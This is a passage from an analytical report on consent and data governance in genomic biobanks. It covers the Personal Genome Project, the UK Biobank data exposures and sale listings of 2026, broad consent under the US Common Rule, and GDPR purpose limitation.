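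Both projects still invite people to enrol. The Harvard project now has over 5,000 participants (*The PGP is not a traditional research study*), against a target of 100,000, and has sequenced about 400 genomes. Since 2015 it has moved towards using genomes that participants have had sequenced elsewhere (Harvard Personal Genome Project, *Participating in the Harvard PGP*) and making more of their cell lines available.

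### Valid, or only honest?

Candour avoids deception, which can be enough to invalidate consent. But the participant still does not know what will happen to her data, and a warning that unforeseen things may happen applies to most decisions. Lunshof and her co-authors concede that broad or blanket consent can never be fully informed, and they aim instead for substantially autonomous consent.

Defenders of open consent could have made a stronger argument from the act of publication. The participant sees her data before the project releases it, so she knows better than a donor to an ordinary biobank what she is disclosing. A woman who publishes a frank memoir cannot predict who will read it or what they will do, and nobody thinks this makes her decision invalid. But publishing something does not permit every act that publication makes possible. Someone who plants a participant's DNA at a crime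 scene wrongs her just as much as if she had never enrolled.

The cell lines are harder to defend in this way. Publishing a memoir does not allow strangers to grow the author's cells, and the consent form states that neither the participant nor the project can choose the kinds of research that use her cells. For cell lines, open consent is close to blanket consent with a very good warning. A participant who objects to her cells being used in assisted reproduction can prevent it only by withholding them.

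Under other forms of consent, a donor who cannot foresee the uses of her sample can rely on limits to the harm, oversight by a committee and the ability to withdraw. A participant in open consent has hardly any of these protections after publication, so nearly everything depends on how well she understood the decision. The exam therefore matters, but it cannot test her on risks that nobody has thought of. A retired geneticist can form a fair picture of the worst that publication might do to her, whereas an 18-year-old faces perhaps sixty years in which laboratories will learn new things from the same data. Both consents are honest and may be valid for the release itself, but the younger participant's is a much weaker reason for exposing her to risks that emerge later.

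### Relatives who never agreed

However well a participant understands what she is agreeing to, her consent does not give anyone permission to expose her family. Suppose her genome shows an inherited variant that one person in a thousand carries. Anyone who reads it and knows who she is learns that her sister has about a one in two chance of carrying it, and her first cousin about one in eight. Her published genome could also help someone identify a brother from DNA he left behind, as happened to Provenzano.

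The project requires consent from a participant's living identical twin, whose genome would be published almost in full along with the participant's. It strongly encourages participants to talk to the rest of their immediate family but does not require it. This distinction is reasonable if the concern is disclosure, because publication reveals a twin's sequence but only the probability that a sister shares a given variant. It is less reasonable if the concern is identification, since a partial match can be enough to identify a sister.

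Requiring every relative's consent would not work either, because a single cousin could veto a whole family's participation and children not yet born could not answer. People also reveal family secrets in memoirs without everyone's consent, but a writer knows what she is revealing about her father. Her genome may reveal things about him that neither of them knows, and may later reveal things about her grandchildren.

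Since the participant cannot consent on her relatives' behalf, exposing them can be justified only if the risk to them is small and the research is worth it. An ethics committee has to make that judgement, as it would for an ordinary biobank. The project could reduce the risk further by letting participants withhold regions of the genome known to matter to relatives, though not all of these regions are known yet.

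## Data access committees and the UK Biobank case

Anyone can download a genome from the Personal Genome Project's website, but most biobanks require researchers to apply to a data access committee. Donors who gave broad consent depend heavily on this committee, because it may be the last body to compare a new study with what they agreed to. UK Biobank opened its collection to researchers on these terms in 2012. Critics dispute some of the studies it has approved, and in April 2026 sellers on a Chinese website offered participants' records.

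### How a committee decides

An ethics committee mainly asks whether a study treats its participants acceptably. An access committee asks whether particular researchers may have particular data for a stated purpose. UK Biobank (2026) describes its own procedure in the report of the Oversight Committee that investigated the April sale:

1. The research institution shows that it has a record of genuine health research and is not in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions.
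2. Staff check each researcher's background and affiliation.
3. The researchers summarise the study, confirm that it is health-related and in the public interest, and say which data they need.
4. UK Biobank's epidemiologists and Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford University, review the application. The Access Committee may also ask the Ethics Advisory Committee or a group of participants for comments.
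5. If the application succeeds, the institution signs a contract whose terms it cannot negotiate. It may use the data only for the approved study, may not pass them on, and must delete them when the project ends, normally after three years.
6. The researchers get access to the data.
7. The institution reports every year. Staff compare its publications and patents with the approved study, and check that the authors include the registered researchers.

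Research teams do not need their own ethics approval, because UK Biobank has a general approval that covers them. Ethox and the Access Committee are therefore responsible for much of the study-by-study review that an ethics committee should do under the CIOMS guidelines.

Data access committees differ in who sits on them. Those at the US National Institutes of Health consist of government staff, while UK Biobank's belongs to the charity's own board. UK Biobank participants have an advisory group, but the Access Committee consults it only on some applications. Participants therefore have no vote on projects. The philosopher Gulzaar Barn points out that they can look up a project in a public list only after it has been approved (*Consent and its discontents*, 2025, a critique of UK Biobank's consent process).

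A refusal rate would give donors some idea of how much protection a committee offers, but UK Biobank's report does not include one. Barn quotes a 2019 article by people involved in UK Biobank, who called access "relatively permissive" and said that review aimed only to ensure that research was viable and met the requirements. More than 4,000 projects received downloads between 2012 and mid-2024. A low refusal rate would not prove that the committee was lax, since researchers may not apply for obviously unsuitable studies. But without the figure, donors cannot tell a careful committee with good applicants from a lax one.

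The committee's task also became harder. At first it released selected data for questions that researchers had set in advance. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, it began to approve exploratory projects, in which researchers search a broad dataset for patterns. A committee can fairly easily decide whether a study of smoking and stroke counts as health research, but it has much less to judge in an exploratory proposal.

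### Consent limits that software can read

A researcher who needs data from ten collections may need approval from ten committees. This can be slow, and the decisions can be inconsistent, since one committee may think that "heart disease research" includes stroke while another does not. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, developed the Data Use Ontology, a shared vocabulary for the limits that donors' consent places on data, to reduce both problems.

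A curator reads the consent form and gives the dataset one main permission, such as health research in general or research on a named disease. The curator can then add conditions, such as ethics approval or non-commercial use only. Researchers describe their project in the same terms. Software checks whether the main permission covers the project's purpose, then checks each condition. Disease names come from a medical classification that places dementia under diseases of the brain, so permission for the wider category also covers dementia.

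Suppose that the university team planning the 2026 dementia study, with a drug company as partner, asked for data under four different consent forms:

| What the consent form allows | How a curator would code it | Result for the dementia study |
|---|---|---|
| Any health research | Health, medical or biomedical research | Allowed |
| Research on diabetes | Disease-specific research: diabetes | Refused |
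| Health research, but no commercial use | Health research, non-commercial use only | Refused, if the team declares the company's part |
| Health research with ethics approval | Health research, ethics approval required | Allowed once the team shows its approval |

Moran Cabili and colleagues tested this approach in 2021 at the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts. They coded 118 of 123 sets of consent limits and all 52 research proposals. The software reached the same decision as the institute's human committee in every case. This is good evidence that software can handle routine requests, and it should make decisions quicker and more consistent. But the test was small and limited to one institution, and the committee's own decisions could have been wrong.

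The software cannot be more precise than the consent form. If a form permits "health-related research", an insurer's study of disease risk gets the same code as a hospital's. The software also relies on the applicant's description of the project, so it would not have prevented UK Biobank's most serious problems.

### What UK Biobank's participants agreed to

Participants gave UK Biobank permission to use their medical records and to store their blood and urine for "health-related research purposes", and gave up all rights to the samples. The consent form described the biobank's purpose as supporting research into the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness, and "the promotion of health throughout society". The information leaflet told participants that researchers in commercial companies "looking for new treatments" might have access, but assured them that insurers and employers would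 not receive any individual's information, samples or test results.

In its founding rules, the Ethics and Governance Framework, UK Biobank promised to ask for further consent to anything the original consent did not cover. During the consultations on the project, some members of the public had wanted to be able to opt out of individual studies. Several respondents had also worried specifically about research by the insurance industry, so UK Biobank knew early on that insurance research might cause trouble.

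At first, an independent Ethics and Governance Council checked that research stayed within the biobank's purposes and served the public interest. UK Biobank later replaced it with an Ethics Advisory Committee of its own board, while the Access Committee made the main decisions about use. Barn notes that critics had called the council "toothless" even when it was independent, so participants may not have lost much protection in practice. But if broad consent is consent to governance, a biobank should at least consult its donors before replacing independent oversight with internal advisers.

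Participants consented to join UK Biobank, but under the UK's data protection law it processes their data on the basis of its "legitimate interests" and the public interest in public health and scientific research, not their consent. A flaw in the consent form would therefore not automatically make the processing unlawful. UK Biobank explains this legal basis in its privacy notice, but the consent documents are older than the current law, and Barn thinks that participants may believe their signature gives legal permission for the research.

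Ian Murray, the minister who announced the sale to Parliament, also blurred the distinction when he told MPs that the data came only from people who had given "explicit consent that this data can be used" (Murray 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). They had agreed to research by scientists around the world but not to the sale of their records online, as Murray acknowledged when he called it an abuse of their trust.

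The complaints about UK Biobank concern three kinds of failure, which need different remedies:

| Failure | What happens | Example at UK Biobank | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval | The committee admits a study that the consent does not cover | Research by insurers, if Barn is right | A clearer consent form and a stricter committee |
| Unwelcome later application | The study fits the consent, but someone uses its results for a purpose that many donors reject | Genetic scores for choosing embryos | Limits in the contract, or a law against the application |
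| Loss of control | Data reach people whom the committee never approved | Files on GitHub and listings on Alibaba's marketplace | Technical limits on what researchers can take away |

### The insurers

In 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had shared data with insurance companies. The approved projects Barn lists include studies of lifestyle and longevity, and work on predicting chronic disease from health records and wearable devices. UK Biobank replied that participants had agreed to health-related research in the public interest by approved researchers from all kinds of academic and commercial organisations. It argued that assessing disease risk more accurately and identifying avoidable risks clearly count as such research.

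The first of Barn's two objections is that participants did not understand what they were allowing, because the leaflets' only example of commercial research was the search for treatments. Participants could have asked for more information, but to ask about insurers they would first have had to think of them as possible users. Barn draws on Onora O'Neill's point that people consent to an act under some description, so consent to research into treatments does not extend to research for pricing risk.

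Barn's second objection is that insurers' research may fall outside the biobank's purpose. Insurers have a commercial interest in using genetic risk to set premiums or turn customers away. If they did so widely, people at high risk might lose affordable cover, and healthy customers might become less willing to share costs with them. Barn compares insurers with the tobacco industry, whose applications UK Biobank once described as "virtually impossible" to reconcile with its rules.

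The first objection is the stronger one. Someone who reads in the leaflet that insurers will not receive any individual's information may well conclude that insurers will not receive data at all. UK Biobank meant only that they would not receive identifiable information. The leaflet did not say that companies could use data only to develop treatments, and a careful lawyer could defend its wording, but people do not read a leaflet the way a lawyer reads a contract. UK Biobank could have avoided the misunderstanding by adding a sentence about research by insurers.

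The argument from the biobank's purpose is weaker because it depends on what insurers do with the results. A finding about sleep and heart disease can help doctors no matter who paid for the analysis, and a law could stop insurers from using genetic tests to set premiums without stopping them from doing health research. Still, a committee that applies a public interest test has good reason to ask what an insurer plans to do with its findings. According to UK Biobank, 31 participants withdrew after the press coverage of insurers, though many others may never have seen it.

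### Scores for choosing embryos

The dispute over embryos began with more conventional research. In 2015 UK Biobank gave a researcher access to data to study the genetics of traits such as height, body mass index and cognitive ability. His team trained a machine-learning model on almost the whole cohort and reported that it could predict height, bone density and educational attainment. Such models produce a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. A clinic can calculate the same score for IVF embryos and help parents choose among them.

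The researcher went on to co-found Genomic Prediction, a US company that offers such tests. It now screens only for disease risk and says that screening for height and cognitive ability is too controversial. In 2023, a second company, Heliospect Genomics, received approval to use UK Biobank data. Undercover journalists found that it claimed to have helped parents select embryos for predicted intelligence, with a possible gain of more than six IQ points.

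Barn describes this as a problem of dual use, where the same research can serve good and harmful ends. Scientists dispute whether such scores can separate inherited ability from environmental effects, and selecting for intelligence has long been linked to eugenics and scientific racism. Some philosophers, including Julian Savulescu, think selection for traits such as intelligence could be beneficial. Barn replies that the biobank needs to take precautions while that debate continues. On this view, the embryo scores arguably broke the terms of consent, because participants had agreed to research for the public good and few would have expected this result.

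UK Biobank says it does not allow race science because findings should not harm people or perpetuate stereotypes. Barn finds it inconsistent to reject race science while approving genetic research on cognitive ability, which can lend support to race science. Barn's warning about how people use such findings is fair, but banning the whole subject would be too crude, because research on how genes affect cognition can also help people with dementia or learning disabilities.

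The two embryo companies raise different questions about approval. A committee may have no way of knowing that a researcher who asks to study height and cognition will later start a company, but it can ask an applicant that is already a company about its business plans. If Heliospect intended to sell embryo selection and the committee failed to find out, that looks more like a mistaken approval than an unforeseen use.

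Barn concedes that stricter ethical review at approval might not prevent objectionable later uses, because they are hard to anticipate. He or she instead suggests restricting research more and warning participants that permitted work may lead to applications they dislike. A narrower remedy would be a contract that forbids researchers from using the resulting scores on embryos. The contract would bind the institution that signed it, but only legislation could stop a competitor from taking the method from a published paper and using it on embryos.

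The consent was probably valid for the 2015 study, since a participant who agrees to research cannot expect to control every use of the resulting knowledge. But her agreement to the study does not mean she approves of embryo selection, and UK Biobank should not present it that way. A donor who objects on moral grounds would have benefited from a plain statement that approved research might include studies of intelligence and reproduction.

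### Copies that UK Biobank could not control

For its first twelve years, UK Biobank let approved researchers download coded records to their own computers. It removed names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers, and relied on a contract to stop researchers from sharing the rest. In 2024 members of the Human Diversity Foundation, a far-right group that promotes race science, told undercover reporters that they had obtained data they were "not meant to have". UK Biobank called the claims of a breach unfounded and said that it had never approved any of the people named. Barn observes that the denial leaves open whether an approved researcher had passed them a copy.

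The evidence of careless sharing is stronger. Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their analyses, and some researchers uploaded participants' records along with the code to GitHub, a website for sharing software. *The Guardian* reported these exposures in March 2026, according to the PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*. Arab48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026) reports that one file contained hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants. UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 takedown notices between July and December 2025, but some of the data stayed online.

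Reporters also tested whether they could find a particular person, using a volunteer's month and year of birth and details of an operation, which the volunteer had given them. They located the volunteer's diagnoses in one of the files. UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation. But a former partner or a colleague might know the same two facts, and somebody who looked up a participant in secret would have no reason to tell the biobank. The test shows that people who know a participant might find her records, though not that strangers could put names to the whole database.

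The listings on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, came to light on 14 April 2026, when an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the biobank. Most offered help with analysis or published statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' records:

| What the seller offered | Where UK Biobank traced it | The institution's explanation |
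|---|---|---|
| Health records of all 500,000 participants | A project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login |
| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of coded identifiers | The screenshot came from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital with the China-Japan Union Hospital; a dataset linked to the listing came from a project led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | No clear explanation so far |
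| Records with some health outcomes | A project at Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |

Ministers initially named three institutions: Second Xiangya, Chao-Yang and the China-Japan Union Hospital. UK Biobank has also banned Tongji. UK Biobank's account relies heavily on what the hospitals told it, which it has had little opportunity to check.

These sales could have happened even if every study the Access Committee approved was sound. The committee had checked the account holders, but at two of the hospitals someone else used their logins. Since August 2024 the research platform had blocked researchers from downloading the original records, but it still let them export their own results, and nobody checked whether those results contained records of individuals. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data and then exported them as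 results.

UK Biobank already knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government not to put GP records on the platform until it had a system for checking exports. Hospital diagnoses, which reveal similar information, were already on the platform. An independent expert appointed by the Oversight Committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sale without the email, because its own monitoring had not detected the listings.

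Alibaba removed the listings, and Murray told MPs that the seller's platform did not believe anyone had bought the data. That is only partly reassuring, since sellers on Xianyu deliver files through other channels, such as cloud storage. A contractor working for UK Biobank did obtain participants' records connected with one listing. América TeVé's *Ofrecen en China por internet datos de salud de 500.000 miembros* reported that Murray also said he could not fully guarantee anonymity, because the data might include sex, month and year of birth, social and economic status and lifestyle.

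### The oversight report and the reopening

UK Biobank's board set up the Oversight Committee in April and published its report on 4 June. All five members already sat on UK Biobank committees, including the chairs of the Access Committee and the Ethics Advisory Committee. They brought useful knowledge but were partly examining their own organisation's decisions. Two of them interviewed seven executives and two participants, whom UK Biobank's head of participant engagement had chosen.

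The committee criticised the executives for telling the board too late and for taking too long to contact participants. The chief executive learned of the listings on 15 April, the board on 21 April and Parliament on 23 April. UK Biobank began emailing participants on 28 April and finished posting letters on 7 May. Many had already heard the news from the media, which was the main reason they were dissatisfied.

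The committee made nine recommendations. The most important for future control of the data were to check every export from the platform, to make researchers delete old downloads and audit whether they had, and to review the whole access process. It also called for research into how easily current AI models could help someone identify participants. The committee warned that a model trained on individual records might reproduce them when prompted, so checking exported tables may not be enough if researchers can also export trained models. The chief executive, Rory Collins, promised participants that UK Biobank would carry out all nine recommendations (Collins (2026)).

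Critics thought the report was too generous to UK Biobank. The campaign group medConfidential objected to the report's account of the Five Safes, a framework widely used to control research data (medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*). UK Biobank described "safe outputs" as a review of researchers' publications, but under the official definition, staff screen outputs to make sure they do not disclose information about individuals. Screening, unlike a review of publications, might have stopped the exports. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said that the data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in a year, although participants had been told from 2006 to 2021 that the biobank would share only anonymised data (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*).

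UK Biobank reported the incident to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, on 17 April. On 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators contacted UK Biobank to find out whether someone outside it had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data unlawfully. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a published decision. The ICO's *IC-491869-W4D0* (2026) concerns an earlier request for details of breach reports from UK Biobank. The regulator withheld part of the information on 7 April, a week before the anonymous email.

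By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw. Of these, 158 had confirmed, roughly one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. Most chose the fullest form of withdrawal, which stops future use. The low number suggests that most people were willing to stay, though some may not have read the message or may have seen little point in leaving after the data had already got out. Others had no choice, because about 57,000 participants had died since joining and UK Biobank had no valid contact details for another 9,000.

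UK Biobank closed its research platform on 23 April and told researchers to expect it back in early May. It was still closed in October, when Collins announced that an independent security firm had confirmed that it met security requirements. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that the platform would reopen in stages once the government and the national bodies responsible for health data had agreed. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reported that more than 20,000 researchers had been without access.

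On the reopened platform, staff will check by hand the files that researchers want to export. UK Biobank plans to automate most of these checks in 2027, because it estimates that doing them all by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Researchers will need two-factor authentication to log in, and the platform will sign them out after 15 minutes of inactivity. This should make borrowed logins harder to use, though a colleague who shares a login can also share the second code.

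The older downloads will be harder to deal with. About 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed deleting the data, and in April 2026 some 1,200 projects still held copies under contracts that run as late as April 2027. Some researchers remain barred because they did not remove participants' data from private code repositories. UK Biobank can audit institutions under its contracts, but its main evidence that a copy has been deleted is still the institution's word.

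## Broad consent in the US Common Rule

The Common Rule, a US federal regulation, lists what a broad consent form must tell people, whereas UK Biobank chose the wording of its own form. The list applies only to institutions that choose to use broad consent, and few seem to have done so.

### What the rule governs

The Common Rule is the US government's policy on research with human subjects. Fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted it in 1991, and institutions have had to comply with a revised version since January 2019. It covers research that these departments and agencies conduct or fund. Lynch, Wolf and Barnes (2019), in *Implementing Regulatory Broad Consent Under the Revised Common Rule*, note a regulatory gap for research that is neither federally funded nor regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, which includes much commercial work. The rule would apply if a university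 used a federal grant for the 2026 dementia study, but it might not apply if the drug company later developed the model with its own money.

The rule also protects only living people whom researchers can identify. A sample is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. Otherwise, research on the sample does not count as human subjects research, and the rule requires neither consent nor ethics review.

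Before the revision, a team that wanted to use a hospital's leftover tissue could ask the patients to consent to the particular study, persuade an ethics committee (an IRB) to waive consent, or use tissue stripped of identifiers.

### The 2015 proposal

In September 2015 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other departments and agencies proposed to require consent for research on all biospecimens, identifiable or not, and broad consent would have been the normal way to obtain it. According to Lynch et al., the regulators were concerned about autonomy and public trust in research. The proposal fits the view that people may care what happens to their tissue even when nobody can trace it to them.

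The proposal drew more than 2,100 public comments, according to the preamble to the final rule in the Federal Register (2017). Most came from individuals, and the parts on biospecimens attracted the most comments. Researchers and patients feared that the change would hold back medicine. Comments published in an analysis by COGR, an association of US research universities, warned that there would be fewer and less diverse samples, and that de-identified samples might become easier to trace, presumably because a hospital that has to prove consent must keep a record of who gave what. State health departments and others involved in newborn screening objected to the cost, which institutions and patient groups put at millions of dollars a year for some screening programmes. Several commenters complained that they could not judge the plan because the government had not yet published its template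 for broad consent or its privacy standards.

The objection about tracing is the strongest, because it suggests that a measure meant to respect donors could expose them. The cost of asking is a good reason to look for a cheaper procedure, but it does not show that people have no claim to be asked. Some commenters suggested one in which the public would be told about such research and could opt out. Others wanted penalties for researchers who re-identify people without authorisation.

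The final rule of January 2017 left research on non-identified samples outside the Common Rule and kept broad consent as an option for identifiable material. Lynch and her co-authors cite criticism that the regulators followed the weight of the comments without directly engaging with the ethical issues. The rule also reduced protection for newborns' blood spots. In 2014 Congress had required consent for federally funded research on them, with or without identifiers, but only until the agencies revised the Common Rule.

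### What the form must say

Section 46.116(d) of the regulation sets out the contents of a broad consent form. It must include:

- the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits and the protection of confidentiality;
- the person's right to refuse, or to stop later, without penalty;
- the types of research that may take place, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover them;
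- the information or samples that researchers might use, whether they might share them, and the types of institution that might do the research;
- how long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely;
- a statement that nobody will tell her the details of particular studies, including their purposes, and that she might have refused some of them (unless the researchers do plan to tell her);
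- a statement that she may not receive clinically relevant results (unless she certainly will);
- whom to contact with questions or after a research-related harm.

Where relevant, the form must also mention commercial profit and whole genome sequencing. Like other consent forms, it must not ask participants to waive their legal rights.

The most valuable item is the statement that the donor might have refused some of the studies. A donor with a moral objection cannot learn from it which studies will offend her, but she does learn that she is leaving the choice of studies to somebody else. UK Biobank's leaflet had no such statement about insurers. The requirement to name the types of institution would also have helped there, though a form that listed only "commercial companies" might still have met it.

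The regulation does not limit how broad the consent may be. SACHRP, a committee whose advice to the HHS Secretary on human research is not binding, recommended in July 2017 that consent forms give examples of contentious uses. Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule* (2017) mentions stem cell research, research on abortion, and population studies whose results may conflict with religious or cultural beliefs.

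### The two exemptions

An institution that obtains broad consent can use two exemptions from most of the Common Rule. Exemption 7 covers storing identifiable samples or information for later research, and exemption 8 covers the later research. SACHRP's *FAQs Relating to Recommendations on Broad Consent* (2018) explain that an institution may use either one without the other.

Both exemptions depend on a "limited review" by an IRB. For storage, the IRB checks that the consent meets the regulation's requirements and is properly documented. If researchers change how the material is stored, it also checks the privacy protections. For a later study, the IRB checks privacy and whether the research falls within the scope of the consent. The second exemption does not cover studies that plan to give participants their individual results, so a team that planned to tell people their predicted risk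 of dementia would need ordinary ethics review.

OHRP's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), a draft from the HHS office that oversees the rule, illustrates the scope of broad consent with the example of a woman who allows research on "a broad range of cancers" using tissue left over from a breast biopsy. An IRB could reasonably find that her consent does not cover a study of Alzheimer's disease but does cover a study of a possible link between cancer and Alzheimer's. If some people might be particularly concerned about the research, OHRP advises IRBs to consider what a person would expect her consent to cover.

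The example shows that a project's description can bring it within scope, and that much depends on a rather light review. One experienced IRB member may carry out this review, which does not include a general weighing of risks and benefits. Exempt studies may involve more than minimal risk, and researchers do not have to report unexpected problems to the IRB unless their institution requires it. Under the CIOMS guidelines, by contrast, broad consent is acceptable because an ethics committee examines every later protocol. If broad consent is consent to governance, exemption 8 gives donors fairly little governance.

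### When a person says no

If someone refuses broad consent, an IRB may not later waive consent for storing her identifiable material or using it in secondary research. Otherwise, an institution could get an IRB's permission to go ahead despite her refusal.

The regulation does not define refusal, but SACHRP recommended counting only an explicit written or spoken "no". Silence would be neither permission nor refusal, so an IRB could still waive consent for people who had not replied. SACHRP also recommended that a refusal not stop other institutions from asking the same person for broad consent, or unconnected researchers from seeking a waiver.

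Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 patients for broad consent to research on their leftover samples, and 7,000 agree, 1,000 refuse and 2,000 do not answer. The hospital can use the samples of those who agreed under the exemptions and, on SACHRP's reading, apply for a waiver for those who did not answer. It cannot get a waiver for the 1,000 who refused. If it had asked nobody, it could have applied for a waiver for all 10,000. The rule is right to respect a refusal, but it means a hospital that asks for broad consent risks losing the chance of a waiver for some patients.

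Refusing broad consent also protects patients less than most would suppose, because the refusal applies only to identifiable material. The hospital may still remove the identifiers from a refuser's sample and give it to researchers. It may do the same after someone withdraws broad consent, unless the consent form promised to end all further use.

### Why few institutions use it

The older routes are still available, and most of them are easier:

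| Route | What researchers must do | What the patient hears |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Explain the study, get her agreement and pass ethics review | The aims and risks of that study |
| Waiver | Convince an IRB that the risk is minimal and the study is impracticable without the waiver | Usually nothing |
| Removing identifiers | Ensure that they cannot readily tell whose sample it is | Nothing about the study |
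| Broad consent | Ask her, record her answer and pass a limited review | The types of research, but not the study |

Removing identifiers is the strongest alternative to broad consent. Rothstein and colleagues point out that once identifiers are removed, US researchers may use the material without notice, consent or outside oversight. They can no longer follow the patient, but a hospital could match her sample to twenty years of records before removing the identifiers, which would be enough for many studies. For records alone, a separate exemption covers research on identifiable information that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already regulates. This exemption does not require broad consent, although HIPAA may still require the patient's authorisation or a waiver.

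An institution that asks for broad consent has to keep track of the answers. A woman who refuses at a university's cancer clinic may visit its heart clinic a month later, and staff there need to know that she refused. SACHRP recommended systems to prevent repeated requests, and Bloomberg Law predicted that the need for tracking would limit how widely institutions used broad consent.

California State University, Monterey Bay, cited tracking as its reason for not adopting broad consent. *Implementation EXCEPTION to the Revised Common Rule*, an undated notice from the university's committee for the protection of human subjects, calls the tracking requirements "excessively burdensome" for researchers. The committee has also put off the two exemptions that rely on broad consent until OHRP provides more guidance. The University of Rochester's *Guideline for Exempt Status Determination* also leaves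 out these exemptions, citing a lack of federal guidance. It is dated 21 January 2019, the day general compliance with the revised rule began.

Some guidance on broad consent exists. HHS's *Revised Common Rule Q&As* (2018) has a section on it, and SACHRP has offered a template. But the official guidance gives institutions little help with the question they most need to answer, whether their consent forms are good enough. OHRP's 2023 draft explicitly does not address what information would satisfy the required elements.

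The number of institutions that use the broad consent option is unknown. Between August and October 2017, a working group surveyed 61 research centres in a network that the US National Institutes of Health funds to speed up medical research. All 61 replied, and 24 reported no policy work on consent to future research. The other 37 had a policy, were preparing one or described some other arrangement for contacting patients about later studies, storing samples or sharing clinical data. The survey defined consent to future research much more widely than the regulation does, so not all 37 were preparing to use the new option. Some counted a line in an ordinary study's form that allowed researchers to contact the participant again.

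The survey was also done before the revised rule took effect, and many hubs were unsure how their policies compared with it. No later count of uptake appears to have been published. The claim that uptake is low therefore rests on the incentives, on notices like the two above, and on the 2019 judgement of Lynch and her co-authors that institutions were unlikely to use the option.

### What 54 forms told participants

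Many researchers use broad consent in the ordinary sense without relying on the Common Rule's version, and SACHRP advised that such consent forms should remain effective. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* (Anek, Dukaew and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 separate broad consent forms from international clinical trials with a site at Chiang Mai University in Thailand. The university's ethics committee had approved the forms between 2019 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each form for 15 items from the Common Rule and the CIOMS guidelines.

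Most items appeared in more than 90% of the 54 forms. All the forms had complete consent documentation, and 53 fully explained that taking part was voluntary. But 35 left out or did not fully explain what broad consent means, which is that participants will not be told the details of later studies, and 28 left out or did not fully explain commercial profit.

The explanation of broad consent took up 0.6% of the text on average, or about 13 words in a form of nearly 2,200. Forms that included an explanation often said only that researchers would not contact the participant again for permission, without warning her that she might have refused some of the studies. The English versions also required roughly a tenth-grade reading level, above the recommended sixth to eighth grade.

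Anek and colleagues think that such omissions may make consent invalid. This is plausible for a participant with moral objections, who may not realise that she has handed over the decision. Their results are weak evidence about practice in the United States, because every form came from one Thai committee's files and some of the trials may not have been subject to the Common Rule. The study also did not test what participants understood, and a nurse may have explained what the form left out.

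### An end date for access to records

A broad consent form under the Common Rule must state how long researchers may use the material, but that period can be indefinite. HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which controls when doctors and hospitals may release records, normally requires an authorisation to have an expiry date or event. An authorisation for research can instead list "none", so a single signature can give researchers access to a person's health records for life.

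The five-year limit that Rothstein and colleagues propose would require an amendment to the Privacy Rule. They add that biobanks could adopt the limit voluntarily, or an IRB could require it when approving a biobank's consent document.

Researchers would lose the new records of donors who refused to renew or could not be found, but far fewer than under a scheme that asked donors about every study. If 90% of the remaining donors renewed each time, about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of the original donors would still supply new records in the last five years of a twenty-year follow-up.

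A harder objection is that a fixed renewal schedule doesn't reflect how sensitive the records are. If the 25-year-old has a psychiatric admission in the first year, researchers can read about it for four more years before anyone asks her again, while a donor whose records contain only flu jabs gets the same request. Rothstein and colleagues also discuss segmentation, which would let patients block access to categories such as mental or reproductive health. Segmentation protects sensitive entries from the day a doctor writes them, but it has received little support in the United States and works only for categories that somebody has listed. The two measures would work better together, with segmentation for predictable concerns and renewal for the rest.

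The amendment would also have to restrict waivers of patient authorisation, which HIPAA already lets an IRB or privacy board grant for research under certain conditions. Otherwise, a biobank could seek a waiver for everyone who had not answered its renewal letter. If the waiver were granted, the five-year limit would protect only people who had written back to refuse.

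## Purpose limitation and further use in European data protection law

US law lists what a broad consent form must contain, whereas European Union law starts from the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to almost any use of information about identifiable living people, regardless of who funds the research. In a biobank, it covers medical records and the information a laboratory obtains from samples, but not the blood and tissue themselves.

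### The rule and its exception for research

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. For example, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a sofa may not pass it to a political party.

Under the same article, scientific research counts as compatible with any original purpose, provided researchers adopt the safeguards in Article 89(1). They may use no more data than they need, should replace names with codes where possible, and must use anonymous data if that would serve the purpose.

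For most other new purposes, the organisation has to judge compatibility itself. Article 6(4) lists five factors that it must consider:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, especially whether they concern health, genetics or another sensitive subject;
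- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or coding.

The article gives these factors no weights. The organisation that wants the data applies them first, although a regulator or court can overrule its assessment.

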